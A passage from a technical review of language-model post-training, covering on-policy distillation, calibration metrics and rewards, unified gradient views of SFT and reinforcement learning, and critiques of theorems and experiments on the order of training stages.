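| | 100 km | 62 miles | 100 miles | 62 km | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
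|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49% | 49% | 1% | 1% | – | – |
| Student that spreads | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Student that commits | 96.04% | 0.04% | 1.96% | 1.96% | 3.14 | 0.67 |

Forward KL is lower for the student that spreads its probability, although half of its answers are wrong. The student that commits to kilometres does badly on this measure because it almost never writes "62 miles", which the teacher writes half the time. Reverse KL is lower for the student that commits to kilometres, because that student is right 96% of the time and reverse KL only slightly penalises leaving out one of the teacher's two usual answers. A student that committed to miles would do just as well.

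Song and Zheng (2026) plot the same contrast in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*. The teacher's distribution has two peaks, and the student's can have only one. Forward KL produces a wide hump that covers both of the teacher's peaks and the valley between them, while reverse KL produces a narrow hump over just one of them.

The direction of the KL can be chosen separately from the source of the text. In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) let the student write the text and applied either direction of the KL at each token. The best direction depended on the task, and moving towards reverse KL made the outputs less varied. Training on the student's own text helped more consistently. Its gains on summarisation, translation and arithmetic were about twice those of older distillation methods.

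### One update of on-policy distillation

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 report by Kevin Lu, describes a simple version of OPD. One update has three steps:

1. The student samples responses to a batch of prompts, and the algorithm records the probability the student gave to each token it picked.
2. The teacher reads each response and computes its own probability for each of those tokens, given the prompt and everything the student had written up to that point. It writes nothing itself.
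3. The algorithm gives each token an advantage, ln(teacher's probability / student's probability), and updates the student as in reinforcement learning.

In the example about Australia's capital, if the student picks "Sydney", the advantage is ln(0.15 / 0.6) = −1.39, and the update makes that choice less probable. If it picks "Canberra", the advantage is ln(0.8 / 0.3) = +0.98. The average advantage over the student's own choices is the negative of the reverse KL, so raising this average brings the student closer to the teacher. In code that already has a KL penalty, this method may only require replacing the reference model with the teacher.

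Unlike GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same advantage, OPD can locate a mistake. The report shows a student's answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student treated it as plain arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. The teacher gave its worst scores to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty, because it followed predictably from that reasoning.

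As Song and Zheng explain, a negative advantage in this version lowers the sampled token's probability without indicating what should replace it. The scores of the other tokens rise in proportion to the student's current probabilities, so a token the student rates as very unlikely gets almost no increase, even if the teacher prefers it. Comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token at each position, or at least for the teacher's top few, reduces the problem. Otherwise OPD mainly reshapes what the student can already do, and developers often run SFT first to make responses like the teacher's more probable.

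### What it costs

Thinking Machines Lab compared three ways to improve an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. SFT on teacher-written answers to 400,000 prompts had already brought the model to 60%. The table below gives computation in units of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and its last two rows include only the computation used for OPD or reinforcement learning after that starting point.

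| Method | AIME 2024 | Student's computation | Teacher's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 400,000 prompts | 60% | 3.8 | 8.5 |
| SFT on 2 million prompts | about 70% (extrapolated) | 15 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning | 68% | similar to 2 million prompts of SFT (estimate) | – |
| OPD | 70% | 0.82 | 0.84 |

By this count, OPD used one-ninth as much compute as more SFT if the teacher's texts already existed, and about one-thirtieth if someone had to generate them. Only the first and last rows come from the lab's own completed runs. The lab extrapolated the larger SFT run from a trend and took the reinforcement learning result from the Qwen team, which started from a similar model. The Qwen team's comparison is cleaner. From a starting score of 55.0%, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, and OPD reached 74.4% in 1,800.

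Neither comparison includes the computation needed to create the teacher. In another experiment, the lab trained a base model with reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps, while the original run had taken 70, and the lab estimated that this took 50 to 100 times less computation. According to the lab, reinforcement learning spends most of its computation searching for a good strategy, while distillation only has to copy one that has already been found. So OPD can replace reinforcement learning with less computation only where a suitable teacher exists. It is better suited to what Zhao and colleagues call consolidation, which includes merging several specialist models and restoring behaviour that later training has damaged.

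The strongest teacher isn't always the most suitable one. *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that distilling a 4-billion-parameter student from a 32-billion-parameter teacher instead of an 8-billion-parameter one lowered the student's average accuracy from about 33% to 29%. In some runs, the reverse KL between student and teacher kept falling after accuracy had peaked, so a student can get closer to its teacher while getting worse at the task.

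On-policy self-distillation uses one model as both teacher and student, instead of a stronger model as the teacher. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the teacher's prompt includes a worked solution, while the student's has only the question. The paper reports that this method did better on mathematics than off-policy distillation and used fewer tokens than reinforcement learning. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) tested five models already trained to reason at length and found that self-distillation made them worse on long reasoning traces.

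### Three measures of confidence

A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. As an equation, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines it this way for classifiers, whose confidence is the probability of the chosen label. With language models, researchers measure confidence in three ways.

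**Token probability** is the probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer. It works well for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. In free text, "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" split the probability between them even though they are the same answer. If the model reasons before answering, the reasoning usually determines the answer, so the probability is high whether or not the reasoning was sound.

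**Agreement** is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. If 14 of 20 responses name Canberra, the model's confidence in Canberra is 70%. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups answers by meaning before counting them, so paraphrases count as the same answer. This method requires many responses to each question.

**Stated confidence** is a percentage the model writes, such as "Confidence: 85%". It is easy to obtain and easy for a user to read, but the model generates it like any other text, and ordinary training for correct answers does not tie it to the other two measures. A finding that training damaged calibration therefore applies only to the kind of confidence the researchers measured.

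The point at which a model states its confidence also matters. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can only estimate its chance of solving a given kind of problem before it reasons, whereas afterwards it can judge a particular solution.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the group. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 55% right:

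ECE = 0.6 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14

This model is overconfident in both groups, but its confidence is still informative because its higher-confidence answers are right more often. Finlay and colleagues warn that ECE does not measure this. The model got 64 answers right in total, so a model that gave the same answers with 64% confidence each time would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would be useless for spotting mistakes.

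The Brier score partly fixes this. It is the average of (q − c)², where q is the confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The first model scores 0.25, and the one that always gives 64% scores 0.230. A model that gave 70% for the first group and 55% for the second would do best, at 0.225. Researchers often add AUROC, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. A model that always gives the same confidence gets an AUROC of 0.5.

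### Correcting confidence after training

Temperature scaling corrects token probabilities without changing the model's weights. It divides the model's scores by a number T, as Hinton and colleagues did to soften a teacher's probabilities. The engineer chooses the T that gives the right answers the highest probability on a held-out set of questions. An overconfident model needs a T above 1. Dividing all the scores by the same T doesn't change their order, so the top answer and the accuracy stay the same. On one image classifier, Guo and colleagues reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% this way.

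They also found a reason for the overconfidence. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its loss by assigning higher probabilities to the correct labels. In one of their runs, the loss on new images rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Similarly, during InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) step, the quality of the outputs improved while the loss on held-out data got worse.

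The temperature T is hard to choose for a general language model because users ask about many subjects, and Jin and colleagues note that a temperature fitted to one dataset often fails on another. Changing the temperature is guaranteed to preserve accuracy only when the model picks the top option from a list. If the model samples a long response at the new temperature, the response itself changes.

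### Rewarding honest confidence

Under ordinary RLVR, a lucky guess earns as much as a justified answer and an honest "I don't know" earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q after its answer and subtract the Brier score from the reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

They call this reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The expected penalty for saying q is

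0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q²

which is 0.30 for saying 100%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.21 for saying 70%. No other percentage does better than 70%, because the expression equals 0.21 + (q − 0.7)². Scores that are best when the stated confidence equals the true probability are called proper scoring rules.

The penalty alone would give a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose, since an answer that is certain to be wrong incurs no penalty if the model states 0% confidence. The correctness term prevents this. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which increases with p. It is 0.49 for the answer in the example and 0 for the deliberately wrong one.

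Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with any proper scoring rule whose penalty is bounded, if the correctness term has enough weight. A logarithmic penalty is unbounded. With it, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, so the model could get a higher reward by answering wrong on purpose.

In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model was trained on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which had been removed. Ordinary RLVR reached 63.0% accuracy with an ECE of 0.37, and RLCR reached 62.1% with an ECE of 0.03. The RLVR model's ECE and Brier score both equalled its error rate, as happens when a model gives 100% confidence almost every time. A separate classifier, trained afterwards to predict when the RLVR model was right, brought ECE down to 0.07. Good calibration on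 familiar questions can therefore be added after the main training run, although the classifier requires running a second large model.

Long answers are harder to calibrate, because a single percentage can't describe a biography with twenty separate claims. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) train a model to state its confidence in each claim. One combined objective was enough for short answers, but for long ones they found that a joint reward for accuracy and calibration pushed the model towards high confidence in everything, so they trained the two in separate stages. They first use DPO to train the confidence statements, on pairs of responses with the same claims but different confidence. They then use GRPO to improve the claims, without applying any reward to the confidence tokens.

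### When a student copies its teacher's confidence

A student model that copies its teacher's confidence perfectly will be overconfident if it is less accurate. For example, a teacher that assigns 90% confidence to its answers on certain questions and gets 90% of them right is calibrated, but a weaker student that learns to assign the same confidence and gets only 60% right is not. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that in long tasks the student's errors lead it into situations the teacher rarely meets, where the teacher's confidence is unreliable. Training on the student's own text, as in on-policy distillation (OPD), might help, but the review found no test of whether OPD narrows the gap between the student's confidence and its accuracy.

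Self-distillation makes the problem worse because the teacher has access to the solution. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Illusion of Certainty* that where a response states its confidence, the teacher assigns most of its probability to values near 100%, and the loss trains the student to match those probabilities without access to the solution. In one of their tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, self-distillation raised accuracy on science questions from 31% to 49% and average stated confidence from 90% to 97%. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed only because accuracy rose more than confidence did.

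The proposed remedy is to sample several answers from the student and replace the stated confidence with the percentage that are correct before the teacher scores the response. The student still learns its reasoning from the teacher, but its confidence target now comes from its own accuracy. In the same test, the correction went too far, lowering average confidence to 38%, about 12 points below accuracy.

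## Mathematical arguments about unity and order

On-policy distillation can run on reinforcement learning code if a teacher replaces the reference model. Other post-training methods are just as closely related mathematically, and some researchers conclude that they all pursue one objective. Researchers have also studied the order of training stages and tried to prove that a later stage must damage what an earlier one achieved. Both claims could be true, because two training runs can share an objective and still change a model in different ways.

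### Supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning

Take a prompt x with one example response y*. SFT moves the weights along the gradient of ln π(y* | x). Reinforcement learning samples a response y from the model and moves the weights along the gradient of ln π(y | x), multiplied by the reward. Suppose the reward is 1 if y is exactly y* and 0 otherwise, and the algorithm also divides each step by the probability of the sampled response. The average step is then

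Σ π(y | x) × [1 if y = y*, otherwise 0] / π(y | x) × gradient of ln π(y | x) = gradient of ln π(y* | x)

Only y* contributes to the sum over all possible responses, and its probability cancels, leaving the SFT step. If the model gives "Canberra." a probability of 0.2, it writes that response one time in five, and each time the step is five times as large as the SFT step.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use this derivation in *On the Generalization of SFT* to explain why SFT often generalises less well than reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues rely on the same step when they claim that training with both "collapses to the RL objective". Wu and colleagues are more careful and call their reading of SFT a "theoretical lens".

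Caution seems right, because this reward changes whenever the model does. Its average in the example is 0.2 × 5 = 1, and it would still be 1 if the model gave "Canberra." a probability of 0.9, so training cannot increase it. The equation matches two gradients at one moment, but it does not give SFT and reinforcement learning a common quantity to maximise.

A better test is whether the two objectives have the same best policy. In the earlier example, 70% of the example responses open with a greeting, so the best policy under SFT greets the user 70% of the time. Now suppose a reinforcement learning algorithm gives a reward of 1 whenever the model's choice to greet or not matches that of a randomly drawn example. Greeting has an average reward of 0.7 and not greeting has 0.3, so the best policy greets every time. The two objectives have the same best policy only when each prompt has a single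 right response.

*GFT* (2026) describes SFT as a degenerate form of reinforcement learning, with a very sparse reward and high variance. That would be true if SFT sampled its responses from the model. If a response has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the model writes the whole response about once in 38,000 attempts, and the algorithm would then have to take a step 38,000 times as large. SFT instead takes each response from the dataset and makes an ordinary step without waiting for the model to produce it. SFT can therefore teach behaviour the model never produces, which is its main practical advantage over reinforcement learning but is not visible in the equation.

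The factor of 1/probability also has a large effect in practice. Wu and colleagues cancel it with dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability. If the three tokens of "It is Canberra" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, SFT raises their scores in proportion to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, while DFT raises them in proportion to 0.25, 0.16 and 0.09. "Canberra", the token the model got wrong, therefore gets the largest update under SFT and the smallest under DFT.

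Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics examples. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average score on five tests rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with SFT and to 31.6% with DFT. Llama 3.2 3B started at 1.2% and reached only 3.2% with SFT and 4.7% with DFT. DFT may suit models with prior knowledge of the subject, because it mostly strengthens tokens that already have high probability.

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) interprets SFT the same way but proposes nearly the opposite correction. Most reinforcement learning algorithms subtract an expected reward from the actual one, but SFT in effect subtracts zero, so every example has the same advantage. The proposed method subtracts the model's current success rate on the question. An example gets an advantage of 0.1 if the model answers that question correctly 90% of the time, and 0.9 if it does so 10% of the time. The method therefore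 gives more weight to what is hard for the model, whereas DFT gives it less. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because this method weights whole questions and DFT weights tokens, but the formula they share doesn't determine which correction SFT needs.

In *Q&A 3*, a session of his course on post-training, Lambert accepts that the similarities between the loss functions "are very real" and that SFT is the special case in which every example counts as good. He thinks two differences matter more. Reinforcement learning makes responses that did worse than expected less likely, and it trains on the model's own text. SFT does lower the probability of alternatives to the correct token, but only in text that someone else wrote.

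### Distillation as reinforcement learning

The link between on-policy distillation and RLHF is tighter. OPD minimises KL(π ‖ π_teacher), the average of ln π − ln π_teacher over the student's own responses. Subtracting and adding ln π_ref, for any reference model, gives

KL(π ‖ π_teacher) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − average of ln(π_teacher / π_ref)

Minimising the left side therefore means maximising

average of ln(π_teacher / π_ref) − 1 × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

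This is the RLHF objective from earlier, with ln(π_teacher / π_ref) as the reward and β = 1. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out this derivation, and later papers such as *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) and *D²-OPD* (2026) build on it. Unlike the reward in the SFT argument, this reward stays fixed as the student changes, so the two objectives are the same.

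The example about Australia's capital can serve as a check. The untrained student is the reference model, and the best policy multiplies the student's probabilities by exp(reward / β).

| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Teacher | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Reward, ln(teacher / reference) | +0.98 | −1.39 | −0.69 |
| Best policy with β = 1 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
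| Best policy with β = 0.5 | 97% | 2% | 1% |

With β = 1, the best policy is the teacher itself. With β = 0.5, the student goes beyond the teacher in the direction in which the teacher differs from the reference model. Yang and colleagues tried such settings when merging several specialists, each made by applying reinforcement learning to a copy of the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The merged student outperformed all its teachers, a result no other method in their comparison achieved. The choice of reference model also matters when β is not 1, because the reference model no longer cancels. In this respect reinforcement learning is the more general method, and ordinary OPD is the case where β = 1.

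The argument also works in reverse. The earlier proof of the best policy under RLHF amounts to the identity

average of r − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π_best)

The term β ln Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy, so RLHF minimises the reverse KL to π_best. This makes RLHF on-policy distillation from an implied teacher, π_best. DPO has the same implied teacher because its derivation uses the same solution. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves this identity for single tokens and builds such a teacher. The teacher's token probabilities are the base model's, each multiplied by a power of the ratio of a specialist's probability after reinforcement learning to its probability before, then rescaled to sum to one.

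An implied teacher is usually much less useful than a real one. If the reward applies only to complete responses, computing the implied teacher's probability for the next token requires summing over every possible continuation, whereas a real teacher can compute it in one pass. OPD can therefore score every token, while RLHF normally scores only the complete response.

The identity also needs a KL penalty, because without one there is no single best policy to act as the teacher. Lambert describes "quiet omission" of the penalty as the default in leading developers' RLVR, which puts much of current reinforcement learning outside this result. SFT on a teacher's text is also outside it, because it minimises forward KL instead.

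### One formula for the gradient

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the update for each method as a product of four terms:

mask × (1 / denominator) × advantage × gradient of π

The last term is the direction that makes the response more probable, and it is the same for every method. The advantage determines whether the step follows or reverses that direction, and how far it goes. The denominator is a probability that rescales the step. Lv and colleagues call it the "reference policy", but it is different from the frozen reference model in the KL penalty. The mask is 0 for tokens the algorithm ignores for stability, as PPO's clipping does, and 1 for the rest.

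| Method | Source of the text | Denominator | Advantage | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Examples | Current probability | 1 | None |
| REINFORCE | The model | Current probability | +1 or −1 | None |
| PPO | The model | Probability at sampling | Estimated with a value model | Clipping |
| GRPO | The model | Probability at sampling | Relative to the group | Clipping |
| SRFT, when it trains on demonstrations | Examples | 1 | Relative to the group | None |

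SRFT, the last method in the table, applies reinforcement learning to demonstrations and the model's own responses together. Its denominator is 1 because nobody knows how likely the writers of the demonstrations were to produce them. For a token with a current probability of 0.1, this makes the step a tenth the size of an SFT step with the same advantage. Also setting the advantage to 1 gives DFT, so the formula covers a method missing from the original table.

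Lv and colleagues derive the formula from what they call a common objective:

average reward − μ × KL(π_demo ‖ π)

Here π_demo is the distribution of the demonstrations and μ sets their weight. The gradient of this objective is the reinforcement learning step plus μ times the SFT step. They conclude that developers can combine both in one loss "without intrinsic conflict".

That conclusion is too strong, because any two objectives can be added together, even opposed ones. Suppose 70% of the demonstrations open with a greeting, but the reward is 1 for leaving it out and 0 for including it. SFT alone produces greetings 70% of the time, and reinforcement learning alone never does. The common objective produces them 45% of the time when the SFT weight μ is 1, and 7% when it is 0.1. Training stops at these rates because the two weighted gradients cancel. The combined loss produces a compromise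 that depends on the weight the developer chose, but the objectives still conflict.

Lv and colleagues expect every version of the formula to improve the common objective, given enough data and suitable assumptions about where the data came from. The versions differ in bias (error in the average step) and variance (how much the step changes from sample to sample). They acknowledge that neither SFT's denominator nor a denominator of 1 is fully justified for demonstrations, because the theory requires examples of every situation the model could meet. They also cite evidence that SFT followed by reinforcement learning produces a significantly different model from the reverse order. Their algorithm chooses between SFT and reinforcement learning for each question, according to how often the model already answers it correctly.

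### What a shared formula leaves open

The formula describes one update, given a text and an advantage. It doesn't determine which texts the model learns from, and that can matter more than the choice of method. For example, Djuhera and colleagues got very different models by running DPO with identical settings on five datasets.

Two methods with the same average update can learn different things from any realistic amount of training, because training uses a limited number of samples. For example, a very rare response contributes to the average gradient of reinforcement learning even if the algorithm never samples it.

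Training stages can use the same form of objective and still produce very different models depending on their order, which the formula does not describe. Suppose a developer runs SFT to convergence on data in which 70% of responses open with a greeting, then on data in which 10% do. The final model will greet people 10% of the time. Reversing the stages gives 70%, and mixing the datasets equally gives 40%.

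Shao and colleagues published an earlier version of the unified formula alongside GRPO, and it also covers DPO. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested whether methods that fit the formula change a model's internals in the same way. They studied four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, comparing the model before and after a further stage of training in each pair. They estimated how much each internal connection contributed while the models solved mathematics problems. PPO and GRPO generally strengthened the connections and spread activity more evenly across them, while DPO had weak or inconsistent effects. But only one pair used DPO, and it came from a different model family with different training data, so the algorithm may not be the cause.

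### Sorting methods by source and role

Zhao and colleagues also give a general objective, the average of some score over prompts, responses and feedback, but they describe it as intentionally broad and don't base their classification on it. They divide methods first into on-policy and off-policy training, and then by the form of the feedback, which can be target tokens, preferences, rewards, a verifier's checks or a teacher's guidance. They place distillation at this second level.

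Their three roles, support expansion, policy reshaping and consolidation, depend on what training does to behaviour. To define the first two, they treat the text so far as a state s and the next token as an action a. The quantity d(s, a) is how often the model reaches that state and takes that action, as a share of everything it does on a given set of prompts. The model's effective support is the set of pairs that occur often enough to matter:

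effective support = all pairs (s, a) with d(s, a) ≥ ε

where ε is a threshold the analyst picks. Support expansion adds pairs to this set, and reshaping shifts probability among pairs that are in it both before and after training. Pairs can also drop out, which Zhao and colleagues call attrition.

Counting states and actions together shows how a small change can have a large effect. Suppose a model almost never writes "Let me check that", but when it does, it finds its mistake half the time. The model can already correct itself, but it rarely reaches the state where it would. Training that makes the phrase common also brings the correction into the effective support, without training the correction itself.

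The scheme gives a reason for training in stages, because the roles often come in order, with expansion first, then reshaping, then consolidation. Zhao and colleagues identify attrition between stages as a central risk. But the scheme is a set of definitions with rules of thumb for applying them, and it does not predict how much attrition a stage will cause or whether a single mixed run could fill all three roles.

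### Two theorems about order

In *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) try to prove that the later stage unavoidably damages the results of the earlier one. They give one theorem for each order of the two stages, and both theorems assume that the stages draw on the same distribution of prompts.

The first theorem covers SFT followed by reinforcement learning. It assumes that SFT has succeeded perfectly, so that the model gives each response exactly as often as it appears in the examples. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy under the usual KL penalty, with the SFT model as the reference. Taking logarithms of the exact solution gives, for every response,

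−ln π_RL(y | x) = −ln π_SFT(y | x) − r(x, y) / β + ln Z(x)

Averaging over the examples turns the left side into the SFT loss after reinforcement learning, and the first term on the right into the loss before it:

loss after = loss before + C, where C = average of ln Z(x) − average of r(x, y) / β

Z(x) is the average of exp(r / β) over the SFT model's responses, which by assumption have the same distribution as the examples. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average, so C is zero or positive and the SFT loss cannot fall.

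Suppose a prompt has two equally common responses in the examples, A and B, with rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 1. Then

- Z = 0.5 × e¹ + 0.5 × e⁰ = 1.859
- the probability of A becomes 0.5 × 2.718 / 1.859 = 0.731, and that of B becomes 0.269
- the SFT loss rises from −ln 0.5 = 0.693 to −0.5 × ln 0.731 − 0.5 × ln 0.269 = 0.813

The increase of 0.120 equals ln 1.859 − 0.5, as the formula for C requires.

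The algebra is correct, but the theorem shows less than the paper's title suggests. The SFT loss is lowest when the model matches the examples exactly, and the theorem assumes that the model starts there. Any change would then raise the loss, including more SFT on other data or random noise in the weights, so the result is not specific to reinforcement learning.

A higher SFT loss need not mean worse behaviour either. In the example, the average reward rose from 0.5 to 0.731. If A is a correct answer and B a common error, the model has improved, and the loss rose because the model copies the errors in its examples less often. InstructGPT's raters likewise preferred models whose loss on held-out examples had risen.

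The increase can also be zero. This happens when every example earns the same reward, as when the reward is for correctness and all the demonstrations are correct. Reinforcement learning then multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, and rescaling them to sum to one restores their original values.

The result also requires the model to match the distribution of example responses exactly after SFT. Suppose the only example response is "Canberra" and the model gives it a probability of 90% after SFT. Reinforcement learning that rewards the right answer might raise this to 99%, which would lower the SFT loss from 0.105 to 0.010. Niu and colleagues also state their result for an SFT stage that only reaches a low loss, but their proof needs the exact match, and this example shows that a low loss isn't enough.

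The second theorem covers reinforcement learning followed by SFT, and measures the damage by the average reward, J. It assumes that SFT moves the policy by some minimum amount, so that KL(π_SFT ‖ π_RL) is at least a, with a greater than zero. The proof then treats π_RL as a local maximum of J and uses the inequality

J(π) ≤ J(π_RL) − λ × KL(π ‖ π_RL)

for some positive λ and every policy π in the neighbourhood. If this holds, SFT must lower the average reward by at least λ × a.

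The proof fails at the inequality. The policy π_RL maximises reward minus a KL penalty, so it doesn't generally maximise reward alone. In the example with A and B, π_RL gives A only 73.1% because of the penalty. Suppose SFT on new examples that are all A raises this to 90%. The KL divergence from π_RL is 0.088, so the policy has moved as the theorem requires, but the average reward has risen from 0.731 to 0.9.

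The inequality still fails without the KL penalty. A policy that always answers correctly then has the highest possible reward, but SFT could teach it to write "It's Canberra" instead of "Canberra". This would change the policy a lot without lowering its reward.

Any move away from π_RL does, however, lower the reward minus the penalty. The drop is exactly β × KL(π ‖ π_RL), by the identity that makes RLHF a form of distillation. In the example, the reward goes up, but the reward minus the penalty falls by 0.088, from 0.620 to 0.532. Like the first theorem, this only means that leaving the best point of an objective makes that objective worse.

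Niu and colleagues also prove a more modest result that these objections don't affect. If all rewards lie between −R and R, and SFT moves the policy by an average KL divergence of at most B, the average reward can rise by at most R × √(2B), and their proof gives the same limit for a fall. With R = 1 and B = 0.005, the reward can change by at most 0.1. A short or cautious second stage can therefore lower the reward from the first stage only by a limited amount on the same prompts. This is a reason not to assume that any link between the stages causes a serious loss.

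### The experiment on grammar

To test the theorems, Niu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to judge whether English sentences are grammatically acceptable. The dataset has 10,657 sentences from linguistics publications. The reinforcement learning stage used GRPO with a reward of +1 for a right judgement and −1 for a wrong one.

When Niu and colleagues ran SFT first, the loss on the SFT test set jumped as soon as reinforcement learning began and ended above that of the original model. When they ran reinforcement learning first, accuracy fell sharply once SFT began. The resulting model judged 67.2% of sentences correctly, compared with about 69.5% for the original model. They scored this comparison leniently so that an answer in a slightly different format wouldn't count as wrong.

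The rise in loss fits the first theorem, but Niu and colleagues don't report whether accuracy also fell. The drop in accuracy in the other order is a real decline in performance, but a difference of 2.3 points on one task with one small model is weak evidence for a general law. Oddly, training on correct labels left the model worse than it started. The paper gives no accuracy for SFT alone, so the SFT stage may have worked badly regardless of what came before it.

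### Sequential and joint training

Niu and colleagues conclude that developers should treat SFT and reinforcement learning as one joint problem, but their theorems don't compare joint training with a sequence. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, make that comparison for SFT and DPO. They judge a model by a weighted sum of both losses,

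λ × DPO loss + (1 − λ) × SFT loss

and ask how far it ends up above the lowest possible value. This is a fairer test than either loss alone, because it allows the second stage to make up for what it destroys.

They prove that for some datasets the gap never closes, however long the two stages run. The proof constructs a model with a single adjustable number, θ, and two prompts with two possible responses each. One prompt belongs to the preference data and the other to the SFT data:

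- probability of the chosen response to the preference prompt = σ(−θ / 2)
- probability of the example response to the SFT prompt = σ(θ / 2)

These always add up to 1, so the model can improve on one prompt only by getting worse on the other. With equal weights on the two losses, the best compromise is θ = −5, which gives the chosen response 92% and the example response 8%. The split is lopsided because DPO measures progress relative to a reference model that already strongly favours the chosen response.

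In the sequence analysed, DPO first pushes θ down, and then SFT pushes it up for the same number of steps. DPO's push fades once θ falls below about −10, while SFT's stays strong until θ is above 0. If both stages run long enough, θ ends at 0 or higher, where the weighted loss is at least 0.25 above its minimum. More training doesn't help, because SFT keeps lowering its own loss after θ has passed the value that minimises the weighted loss.

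Their alternative chooses each step at random, taking a DPO step with probability λ and an SFT step otherwise. On average this follows the gradient of the weighted sum, and they prove that the gap shrinks at least as fast as (log T) / √T, where T is the number of steps. Going from 10,000 steps to a million makes this factor almost seven times smaller. The model reaches the compromise the developer asked for, but the datasets still conflict, so it still can't do well on both prompts.

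Unlike the theorems of Niu and colleagues, this one involves two different prompts, so the conflict comes entirely from shared weights. If each prompt had its own weight, neither stage would affect the other, and their order wouldn't matter. Real networks are between these two cases because they have billions of weights, but many prompts share them. The proof also covers only models in which the features of each response are fixed, as they are when training adjusts only a network's final layer.

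Fernando and colleagues argue that a KL penalty can't prevent the forgetting because it applies only to prompts from the current stage. A model can stay close to its reference on preference data and still change on SFT prompts that no longer appear in training. This is a good reason not to expect the penalty to preserve everything learned in an earlier stage, although it may still preserve behaviour on prompts similar to the current ones.

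The proof covers DPO followed by SFT, but developers more often do SFT first. Fernando and colleagues tried the usual order on Llama 3 8B and compared it with alternating randomly between the two. Scores on the knowledge test MMLU were similar, at about 73% for sequential training and 73–76% for alternating. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, responses from the sequential models beat reference responses from the preference dataset in 57–66% of comparisons, compared with 86–88% for the alternating models.

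Forgetting explains this gap only indirectly. The sequential models had just finished training on preferences from the same dataset, so one might expect them to do well in this comparison. But they may have lost some of the style of their SFT examples. GPT-4 wrote those examples, and a GPT-4 judge might rate that style higher.

It is also uncertain whether real datasets conflict in the way the proof requires. Fernando and colleagues matched the most similar prompts in their SFT and preference data and found only moderate similarity, mostly in sentence structure rather than meaning. For some matched prompts, the two datasets' preferred responses had almost nothing in common. This might indicate a conflict, but the researchers call the evidence less conclusive than their constructed example.

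## Experiments that change the order of training stages

A theorem can show that a later training stage may damage the effects of an earlier one, but measuring the damage requires an experiment. Researchers keep the starting model, data and tests as constant as possible, change one stage, and compare the final models. If two stages have separable effects, swapping their order should make little difference.

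Acikgoz and colleagues ran the most systematic set of such experiments. The main student was Qwen3-4B-Base and the main teacher was Qwen3-14B. They combined SFT, RLVR and OPD in different ways, and scored each model by its average accuracy on seven tests, six in mathematics and one in science. Before this training, the student scored 18.9%, while the teacher scored 42.1%. Differences of about a point mean little, because three repeats of one distillation run had a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Two of the tests also have only 30 questions each, so one question on either can change the average by almost half a point.

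### Distillation before or after reinforcement learning

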